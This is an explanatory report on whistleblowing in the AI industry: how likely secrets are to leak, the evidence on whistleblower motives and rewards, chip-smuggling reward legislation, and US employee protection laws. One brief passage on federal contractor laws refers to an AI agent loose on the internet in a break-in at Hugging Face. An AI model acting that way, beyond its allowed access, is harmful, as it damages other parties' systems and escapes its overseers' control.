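The physicist David Robert Grimes arrived at a far lower rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which tested whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He used a slightly different formula:

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance of exposure within t years. For a small group and a low p, this formula gives almost the same result as the simpler one. For very large groups, L levels off, so the chance of exposure in the first year never exceeds 63% however many people know the secret. That limit is hard to justify.

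Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI. For PRISM he assumed 30,000 people and six years, which gave a p of about four in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave a figure 60 times higher. He used the PRISM figure to give conspirators the best possible chance of keeping their secret.

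At that rate, 1,000 people would have about a 0.8% chance of exposing a secret cluster within two years, and 50 people would have about a 0.04% chance. The chance would reach 50% with roughly 85,000 people. The 0.1% in the illustration is about 240 times Grimes's figure, so the choice of p affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

The PRISM rate is low largely because Grimes counted 30,000 people as involved. That was roughly the agency's whole staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 people knew about it, the same calculation gives a rate about 30 times higher.

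Grimes's choice of cases pushes the estimate in the other direction. All three secrets in his sample came out, and he could not include secrets that are still hidden. Suppose ten projects each employ 1,000 people for ten years, and one of them leaks at the end. The true rate is one exposure in 100,000 person-years. Someone who knows only about the project that leaked would calculate one in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the one from counting too many people, so his figure is not a safe lower limit.

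Both formulas also assume that each person decides independently, which is unrealistic because people who share a secret have the same employer and contracts, and often similar beliefs. Suppose that in half of all projects the staff are so loyal or so well watched that nobody talks, and in the other half p is 0.2%, so the average is still 0.1%. With 1,000 people over two years, the first half have no chance of exposure and the second half have about a 98% chance, so the average chance is about 49% instead of 86%. Adding another 1,000 people would raise that average only to about 50%.

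Employees' decisions can also influence one another. A resignation or an accident may lead several people to speak at once, and the dismissal of a whistleblower may scare others into silence. The formula also oversimplifies the effect of time. People who have kept a secret for five years are probably more discreet than average or more deeply involved, so the sixth year may be less risky for the company than the first.

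### Three secret weapons programmes

A few historical secrets were large enough to test the formula on. The table's headcounts are rough, and the percentages use the simple formula with both rates. Where possible, the table gives one row for the whole workforce and another for the people who probably knew what the work was.

| Programme | People and years | Chance at 0.1% | Chance at Grimes's rate |
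|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole workforce | 125,000 for 3 years | Almost 100% | 78% |
| Manhattan Project, people aware of atomic work | 1,000 for 3 years | 95% | 1% |
| Israel's Dimona site, whole workforce | 2,700 for 20 years | Almost 100% | 20% |
| Dimona, people allowed into the plutonium plant | 150 for 20 years | 95% | 1% |
| Biopreparat (part of the Soviet biological weapons programme), whole workforce | 30,000 for 16 years | Almost 100% | 86% |

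The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but the public did not learn about the atomic bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. That month, *Life* magazine estimated that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen understood the whole project. Even if each of those few dozen had a 0.1% chance of exposing the project each year, the chance of exposure within three years would be only about 14%. The project therefore gives little reason to expect a large workforce to expose a secret that hardly any of its members know.

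Some insiders did talk, however. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which did not want them made public. Wartime censorship would also probably have stopped newspapers from printing a worker's story. So the formula's 95% looks about right for the chance that someone would tell an outsider, but far too high for the chance that the public would find out.

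Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear site near Dimona, is closer to the engineer in the cluster case. Foreign governments knew about the site and had long suspected its purpose. American inspectors visited it several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. Vanunu was one of about 150 people allowed inside that plant, and he secretly photographed it. The Sunday Times published his account in October 1986, after nuclear scientists had examined his evidence. The account suggested that Israel had far more warheads than most outsiders had thought.

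Twenty years passed before anyone did this. Dimona's 150 people over 20 years amount to 3,000 person-years, the same as the Manhattan Project's 1,000 informed people over three years, so the formula gives both a 95% chance of disclosure. Only Dimona's secret reached a newspaper. Either outcome is possible with a 95% chance, so we can learn little about p from two cases.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had many more staff than Dimona. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its work on them, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By common estimates, Biopreparat alone employed about 30,000 people. Outsiders had clues, including a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

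Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, was the first senior scientist to give the West a detailed account of the programme. He defected to Britain in 1989, about 16 years after the expansion began. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Moscow, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. One such account in Biopreparat's 480,000 person-years suggests a rate of about two per million person-years, half of Grimes's figure. The rate was higher among people who understood the work, since many employees believed, or could tell themselves, that they were working on vaccines and defence.

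An AI company has much less power over its staff than these governments had. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Soviet scientists could seldom travel abroad, and Pasechnik defected while on a trip to Paris. A company can dismiss and sue employees, but it can't stop them from leaving or censor the newspapers, so p is probably higher at a company than in any of the three programmes. That would change if a government also wanted to keep the cluster secret. Employees might then need security clearances and face prison for talking, as the staff of the weapons programmes did.

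## Why do some employees speak, and would rewards bring more forward?

Nobody has measured how likely an AI employee is to report a secret, but researchers have asked whistleblowers in other industries why they spoke. Most gave moral reasons. But employees seem to come forward more often where the law provides rewards, and Congress is considering rewards for tips about smuggled AI chips.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

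*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent between an hour and a half and three hours per case on interviews, news reports and academic sources, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer and the disclosure. Some fields had gaps, so many results are given as ranges. The lower figure is the result if none of the unknown cases had the feature, and the upper figure is the result if all of them did.

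The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his forties at a large organisation. At least 90% worked for the organisation they exposed, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. The outsourced labellers behind several disclosures about AI data would have been unusual in this group. At least 90% also knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas an AI employee may know what the company does but not what it has told others, or the reverse.

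Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases and could not judge the other four. Most of the whistleblowers also had other motives. At least ten had a grudge, and eight hoped to benefit financially, either through a reward or from their employer. Eight wanted protection or anonymity at some point. Harry Markopolos, the outside investigator who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, is the only one who may have acted for money alone. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as altruistic, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose. This probably reduces the bias, but newspaper articles are not a reliable guide to people's motives.

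Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation and half went outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats.

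All 30 people eventually spoke, but they often hesitated first. At least 47% feared social consequences, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. The sample includes no comparable people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent, so it cannot show which concern keeps the most people quiet.

### How fame affects the figures

Both lists include only well-known cases, most of them successful, and this selection affects the figures in different ways.

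| Finding | Share of the 30 cases | Likely effect of choosing famous, successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% | Probably too high, because such lists favour people whom the public admires |
| Financial motive | 27% | Probably too low where rewards exist; only four people used a legal process that could have paid them |
| Retaliation | 57–67% | Probably too high, because a dismissal makes a better story, although the sample also omits people whom retaliation silenced |
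| Sought anonymity | 13% | Too low, because it is hard to become famous anonymously |
| First report outside the organisation | 50% | Probably too high, because a problem that managers fix quietly seldom becomes news |
| Last report outside the organisation | At least 83% | Too high, for the same reason |

Beri and Baker acknowledge the bias towards famous cases. They attribute the low rate of anonymity mainly to this bias, and partly to stress that may have clouded people's judgement. They note that a British study also found whistleblowers turning to more independent recipients over time. Because the sample is small, a result of 27% from 30 cases would be compatible with a true share between about 12% and 46%, even if the lists represented all whistleblowers perfectly.

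Other evidence suggests that more people raise concerns internally first than the even split implies. According to the *Issue Brief* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), three quarters of whistleblowers who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 2021 financial year had first tried an internal channel. The SEC regulates financial markets and has paid for tips since Congress created its reward programme in 2010. A fifth of Beri and Baker's cases came from the intelligence services, whose staff may have had less faith in internal channels.

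### What people say about money, and what they do

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010). All 26 had sued drug manufacturers under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. They all said the reward had not motivated them. They cited integrity, justice and public safety, and a few also wanted to protect themselves from blame. Of the 22 who worked for the companies they sued, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The median reward was about $3 million, and half of the 26 reported health problems caused by stress.

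All of the lawsuits in this sample had ended in settlements, so it leaves out people whose suits failed, though it doesn't select for fame. The interviewees also had the same reason as anyone else to play down money as a motive.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied behaviour instead of stated motives. They identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act therefore often applies, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

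Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Its employees may find fraud easier to recognise or feel more strongly about patients. The study also could not count frauds that stayed hidden. Still, a gap of nearly three to one strongly suggests that money makes a difference. The two studies are compatible if most whistleblowers have moral reasons and a reward allows more of them to act on those reasons. A possible payment of millions may also persuade a lawyer to take a case without charging the client upfront.

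Experiments can isolate the effect of money, because researchers offer rewards to participants chosen at random. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a fraud that benefited their firm and harmed the public. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely. In a similar experiment, Schmolke and Utikal found that rewards, fines for staying silent and a plain instruction to report all made reporting more likely. Laboratory participants play for small sums and don't risk their careers, so these experiments are much better evidence that these measures increase reporting than of how much they increase it.

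### The economic argument for rewards

In its simplest form, the economic argument is that an employee reports if

m + qR > c

Here m is what doing the right thing is worth to the employee, R is the reward, q is the chance of receiving it, and c is the expected cost of speaking, including lost pay and friends. Suppose speaking would cost an employee $1 million and doing the right thing is worth $500,000 to her. A 10% chance of $5 million would exactly cover the difference. Protection against retaliation lowers c, and an office that investigates tips competently raises q. A reward doesn't change the decision of people for whom m already exceeds c, who may be most of Beri and Baker's sample.

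Yehonatan Givati concludes in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) that the best reward is larger when a company gains more by breaking the law and when the employee stands to lose more by speaking. Beri and Baker argue that both are unusually high in AI, because a developer could gain an enormous advantage from breaking a rule and employees risk lucrative careers in an industry where many people know each other. They cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But the reward must stay below the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the difference.

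The right policy also depends on why people report. *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) considers people who want to clear their conscience, prevent harm or punish their employer. Somebody who only wants a clear conscience may report even to an office that seldom investigates. Somebody who wants to prevent harm needs to believe that the office will act. Somebody who wants to punish their employer may be attracted by the size of the fine their employer would face. Many AI employees who have spoken publicly say they want to prevent harm. If they mean it, a slow or weak office would lose their reports however much it paid.

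### False reports, delay and displaced motives

Critics of rewards worry that they will attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that what matters for compliance is how often a false report succeeds, not how many people send one. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

(d − f) × S > g

Suppose the penalty (S) is $100 million, the company would gain $20 million (g) by breaking the rule, and the chance of a penalty if it does so (d) is 30%. Let f be the chance of a penalty if the company obeys but someone falsely accuses it. If f is 5%, breaking the rule adds $25 million to the expected penalties, which is more than the gain, so the company obeys. If f is 15%, breaking the rule adds only $15 million, and the company does better by breaking it.

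The SEC's record suggests that an office can reject most worthless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Informants seeking an award must swear that their information is true, and the SEC can bar people who repeatedly send frivolous reports. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives increased both the number of lawsuits under the False Claims Act and the share that ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted false claims, that share should have fallen.

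Protection can attract false reports too. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider ran an experiment in which some participants could gain protection just by claiming to believe that their employer had done wrong. Both true and false reports increased, so the participants who played prosecutors had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. A stricter rule that based protection on the facts reduced the problem. Such a rule would be hard on AI employees, though, because compartmentalized work often keeps them from knowing all the facts.

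Rewards based on a percentage of penalties might also tempt an employee to wait while the violation grows. Suppose a developer stops sending California its quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. If each missing summary counted as a separate violation and the state paid 30% of the penalties, an employee who reported after one missing summary would receive at most $300,000, while one who waited until four were missing could receive $1.2 million. Reward programmes discourage this by paying only for information the government doesn't already have, so an employee who waits may lose the reward to a colleague who reports first. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

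There is little direct evidence on whether rewards lead employees to delay reporting. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study reported within a year, but few of them had a reward to wait for.

The evidence on whether money displaces moral motives is mixed. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct morally outrageous, a reward added little, and a small reward could be worse than none. Butler and colleagues found no substantial displacement in their experiment. A review of the experiments that Beri and Baker cite also describes the evidence as conflicting. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks, which seems right for ordinary fraud. It is less certain for researchers who think their work could kill people,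 because they already have a strong moral motive and a modest payment might weaken it.

### What a reward would be worth to an AI employee

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects. None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU appears to offer such a reward, but applying the SEC's percentages shows what one would be worth.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a reward of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000 for one violation. Many AI employees have far more than that in equity. One former OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Even the full $1 million penalty would replace only half of a $2 million loss. To replace all of it, a 30% reward would require a penalty of about $6.7 million, and a 10% reward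 would require $20 million.

EU fines change the result because they can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The table assumes the maximum penalty and a loss of $2 million.

| Penalty | Maximum | Reward of 10–30% | Chance of payment needed to offset the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 | No chance is high enough |
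| EU, company with a turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | $3 million–$9 million | 67% at the lower reward, 22% at the higher |
| EU, company with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million–$180 million | 3.3% at the lower reward, 1.1% at the higher |

Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and an informant may wait years for the money. The chance of payment may also be very low. The SEC's 47 awards equaled about 0.2% of the tips it received that year. At that rate, even a $180 million reward would have an expected value of only about $340,000. An engineer with documents has a much better chance than the average tipster, but few people would give up $2 million for that chance.

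Employees who keep their jobs and shares may still lose money by reporting. For someone with $2 million in equity, a 15% fall in the company's value would cancel out the largest possible reward for one Californian violation. By contrast, most contract data labellers presumably own no shares in the AI company, and $100,000 might be many years' pay for a worker in Nairobi.

The three invented employees could expect very different rewards. The data engineer's report would be worth little in California, because the state's training-data law sets no fine of its own. If his company released the model in Europe with a misleading summary of its training content, the same report could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. The researcher in the capability case could receive at most $300,000 per violation in California, and only if the company had broken its framework or withheld a required summary. The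 cluster engineer would probably receive nothing, because US law has no general requirement that companies report clusters.

An American employee with evidence of another kind of violation might already qualify for a reward. The SEC could pay for proof that a company misled its investors about a model, and the False Claims Act could apply if the company defrauded a government customer. But the SEC pays only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. If a state combined that threshold with California's cap on penalties, it would pay no reward for a single violation.

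### What an AI reporting office would do

Beri and Baker propose a single reporting office for the whole AI industry, which could help enforce domestic AI laws, export controls or an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author is also Baker, proposes that employees visit a verifier regularly. The reporting office would instead have to persuade employees to come forward on their own.

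They suggest paying at least the SEC's percentages, and more if penalties are too small for those percentages to compensate someone for a lost career. Penalties should also be large enough to cancel out what a company gains from breaking the law. As the calculation shows, raising the percentage cannot make up for a low cap, so California's legislature would have to change the cap first. Auditors and others who are already paid to find violations might receive less. They also advise governments to introduce the programme gradually, because companies could cite very generous rewards as a reason to resist audits.

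The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and secure its computers against anyone trying to identify informants. The law would forbid retaliation, and people threatened with violence could enter witness protection. Beri and Baker also suggest American S visas, which are for foreign informants, because potential whistleblowers may live anywhere from California to Taiwan.

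Potential informants would have to know about the office and trust it, so Beri and Baker propose mandatory training in AI companies and public endorsements from officials and industry leaders. The SEC's programme started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it. Critics also consider it understaffed, with only 30 to 50 employees to sift its tips, or roughly 500 to 800 tips per employee each year. An AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but someone would have to understand training logs and test results well enough to judge them.

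The tenth recommendation, an advice service, may be the most useful for AI employees. It could help someone decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The data engineer could ask whether a missing dataset has to appear in the company's summary, and when. The cluster engineer could find out whether any reporting rule covers her hall before risking her job.

An office that pays a share of penalties can only reward reports of violations. Coxon's warning about Anthropic would have earned nothing, because he did not accuse the company of misconduct. Sayidali and colleagues note that the employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 faced the same limit under ordinary whistleblower laws, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect some reports of dangers that break no law, but it would not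 pay for them. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending in November.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The closest Congress has come to paying AI whistleblowers is a bill about chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. It would set up a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Under the text the Senate passed (Congressional Record, 2026), an informant could receive 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collects. An earlier version offered rewards only when the penalty exceeded $1 million, but the Senate's text has no minimum.

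Both Americans and foreigners could claim rewards. Informants could report anonymously, but BIS could require their names before paying them, and they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury. The size of the reward would depend partly on how promptly they reported. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would have to start an investigation if it was. Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a statement from the bill's sponsors, says informants would get an update every 30 days, but the bill itself requires one only every 90 days.

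The bill generally denies rewards to people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work, although they are often the most likely to notice one. They could still claim a reward if they had told their supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer at least 120 days earlier. The same exception applies to information that someone obtained by committing a crime, which IAPS considers too broad.

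BIS lacks information. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from the manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to IAPS. BIS learned of this only after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei chip. BIS is also reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about the violation, according to Lawfare. Unlike a dismantled chip, an employee's internal e-mails could provide that evidence. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine in the case, so a similar tip could in principle earn $100 million to $300 million.

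Most rewards would be far smaller. Smuggling often involves small resellers abroad, and BIS may be unable to collect much from them. Since the 2011 financial year, BIS's penalties have totaled a median of $29 million a year. If informants had prompted every penalty, they would have shared $2.9 million to $8.7 million in a typical year. IAPS hopes that better tips would lead to more penalties.

Singaporean police arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers in March 2025 after an anonymous tip. IAPS cites the case as a sign that insiders are willing to talk, although there is no evidence that the informant was an insider. BIS already refers informants to a Treasury programme that covers sanctions and money laundering, but that programme doesn't pay informants when the only result is a civil penalty from BIS.

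IAPS thinks that hardly anyone would stage a violation to collect a reward, because the rewards would come from fines on the wrongdoer. It is more worried that BIS could be tempted to pursue unjust penalties, because the Senate's text allows the agency to spend money left over after the rewards on general enforcement. IAPS would limit the spending to rewards and the programme's core functions.

The act would help the cluster engineer only if the hidden hall involved an export violation, which a hall in the United States normally would not.

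The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May and sent it to the House, which held it at the desk instead of referring it to a committee. There appears to have been no vote since. In December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill, but she did not say whether the package includes the whistleblower programme. If Congress does not pass the programme in some form before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

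## Which laws protect an employee who reports?

Some employees would report without a reward if they could be sure of keeping their jobs. But private employers in the United States can normally dismiss people for any reason or none, and no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, describes a patchwork of narrower protections. Federal statutes protect people who report certain problems in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. States have their own statutes, and judges in many states stop employers from firing someone for a reason that violates clear public policy, though their rulings are hard to predict.

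Almost all of these laws provide a remedy only after the company has retaliated. The company can still dismiss the employee, who then has to complain to an agency or sue, and may wait years to get her job back or be compensated.

### California's general law

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, so LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It covers employees in any role at any private or public employer in the state, but generally not independent contractors. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, but she doesn't have to be right. She can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to her manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the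 problem. The law also protects her if she refuses to take part in something illegal.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue for lost pay and other damages, and a court can award her a penalty of up to $10,000. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for a legitimate reason. This rule favours employees, because a company can nearly always find some fault with a person's work.

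California's attorney general also runs a hotline for reports of violations and refers calls to the appropriate agency. The law protects these calls but not calls to a newspaper. It also has an exception for trade secrets, which could matter a great deal to an employee who takes files.

The violation has to be of American law. If the engineer in the cluster case discovered that her company had hidden a large model from the European Commission, she would have evidence that it had broken EU law, but not a state or federal statute. She would be safer reporting that the company had made a false statement about the same facts to an American agency or to investors, if she had reason to believe it had.

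LawAI's main criticism of section 1102.5 is that it doesn't cover dangers that break no law. For example, a company might release a model after its own tests showed that the model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. When LawAI wrote, an employee who reported this might have had no legal violation to report. SB 53 has since closed part of the gap by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An employee who reasonably believes that a large developer broke a promise in its framework can now report a violation of state law, even if SB 53's own whistleblower provisions don't cover that employee.

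### SB 53

Those provisions protect only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher in the capability case would probably qualify, but the data-centre engineer and the data engineer probably would not, even if they came across evidence of a catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of the bill protected contractors as well as employees, according to LawAI. Late amendments narrowed the definition of who was covered, and whistleblower advocates criticised them for it. The criticism is fair, because the people who notice that something is missing from a company's account are often not the people whose job is to manage risk. Another change favoured employees by lowering the threshold for a serious risk. The earlier version required a threat of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of a billion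 dollars in damage, and the final law reduced the number of people to more than 50.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, which section 1102.5 already lets any employee do. SB 53 adds protection for reporting that a catastrophic risk created by the developer's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", even if no law has been broken. The employee again needs only reasonable cause to believe this danger exists. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate.

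These limits could leave a careful employee unprotected. For example, an employee might report a test showing that a model gives extremely effective advice on conventional explosives. LawAI used this example to criticize the earlier version of the law, and it still applies because the final law's list of catastrophic risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not conventional explosives. An employee could also lose protection by reporting to the wrong office. The California Office of Emergency Services seems an obvious place to send a warning because it receives developers' summaries of internal risk and their incident reports, but it isn't a protected recipient for reports of a danger that breaks no law.

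Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case is pending. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first public indication of how many people use the law.

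### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois protect employees in every industry who report dangers, and neither state requires a catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among state laws, which mostly protect only reports of violations. Illinois is another exception. LawAI notes that its whistleblower statute covers an employee who believes in good faith that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

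New York's law covers current and former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's activity is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, they expect the employer to destroy evidence. A court can order the employer to reinstate the person and pay lost wages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously. The law could therefore protect an evaluator in a company's New York office who reported a danger that would probably kill ten people, while a colleague in San Francisco who reported the same danger might not be protected.

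In September 2026 New York's attorney general called for tips about AI companies. Whether an employee who responds is protected depends on the law that covers their job. A Californian who reports a violation to New York's attorney general should be protected, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency. If they report only a danger, SB 53 requires them to go to California's attorney general or a federal authority to be protected. New York's AI safety law was not yet in force in September, so the early tips could not have been about breaches of it.

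### Laws that protect investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of the SEC's rules. An employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and if the department hasn't decided within 180 days of her complaint, she can go to federal court. She can win her job back, lost pay with interest, and her costs. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that she does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

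The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies with publicly traded securities and others that must file reports with the SEC. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the federal bill of that name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. Employees of a private AI developer with a publicly traded customer might therefore be covered in some circumstances, but they could not count on it.

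Sarbanes-Oxley has covered staff at Google DeepMind and Meta for years, because Alphabet and Meta are listed. It appears to have covered Anthropic's staff since the company's reported stock-market listing in November 2026. If an Anthropic security engineer tells her manager in December that the company exaggerated its safeguards to investors, the law protects her as long as she reasonably believes that this misled shareholders. It probably would not have protected her if she had made the same report in August, before the listing.

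Anthropic's listing adds less protection for employees in California than for those elsewhere in the country. Securities fraud already violated federal law when the company was private, so section 1102.5 protected Californians who reported it. Their main gain is that Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers to send such disputes to private arbitration under an agreement signed beforehand, which can happen to claims under state law. The listing does not protect employees in any state who warn that the technology itself is dangerous, so Jacob Coxon's warning would have been no better protected in December than it was in September.

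The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers people who report possible violations of securities law to the SEC, whether their employer is listed or private. Its remedies are stronger, since the employee can go straight to federal court and win double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act protects only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. If an engineer at a private company tells the compliance officer on Monday, loses her job on Friday and writes to the SEC a week later, Dodd-Frank doesn't cover the dismissal. About three quarters of the people who go to the SEC raise the problem internally first, so the rule is badly suited to how employees behave.

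Retaliation can also be a crime. Gitau and colleagues cite a provision of Sarbanes-Oxley that sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The provision does not cover reports to Congress.

### Companies with federal contracts

Two similar statutes protect the staff of federal contractors, one for most agencies and one for the Defense Department and NASA. Both cover reports of waste, mismanagement and violations of law related to a contract. They also cover evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the wording does not require the danger to come from the contract work. The statutes might therefore protect a contractor's AI employees who report other dangers, though a court might still require some connection to the contract.

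The employee must reasonably believe what she reports, and she can report it to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement or a responsible manager. Journalists are again not on the list. If she complains of retaliation, the inspector general investigates, and the agency can order the company to reinstate and compensate her. She can later sue.

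In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the whistleblower laws for federal contractors have at some point covered a good part of the frontier AI industry. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. They consider it unclear whether any current law would protect that employee. The contractor laws might, if OpenAI had a federal contract at the time. But a court would also have to accept that an agent loose on the internet endangers public safety as well as other companies' computers, and few employees would want to rely on that argument.

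The contractor laws do not prohibit some reprisals that a federal official orders the company to carry out. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act in May 2026 to protect employees from these reprisals, and the House took up a similar bill in July. It is unclear whether the change has become law. It would matter most if the White House supported a secret AI project, a situation that Daniel Kokotajlo fears.

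### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A single federal statute would remove much of this guesswork. Justin Smulison of the National Whistleblower Center points out that AI workers lack the clear protection that nuclear and aviation workers have (Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*). The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S.1792 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and its House counterpart is H.R.3460.

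The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a security weakness through which someone could steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to people's health or safety or to the country's security.

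Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to act. A reasonable belief would be enough to qualify for protection. The remedies combine features of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. An employee could file a complaint with the Labor Department and, if the department takes more than 180 days, seek a jury trial in federal court. Relief would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights.

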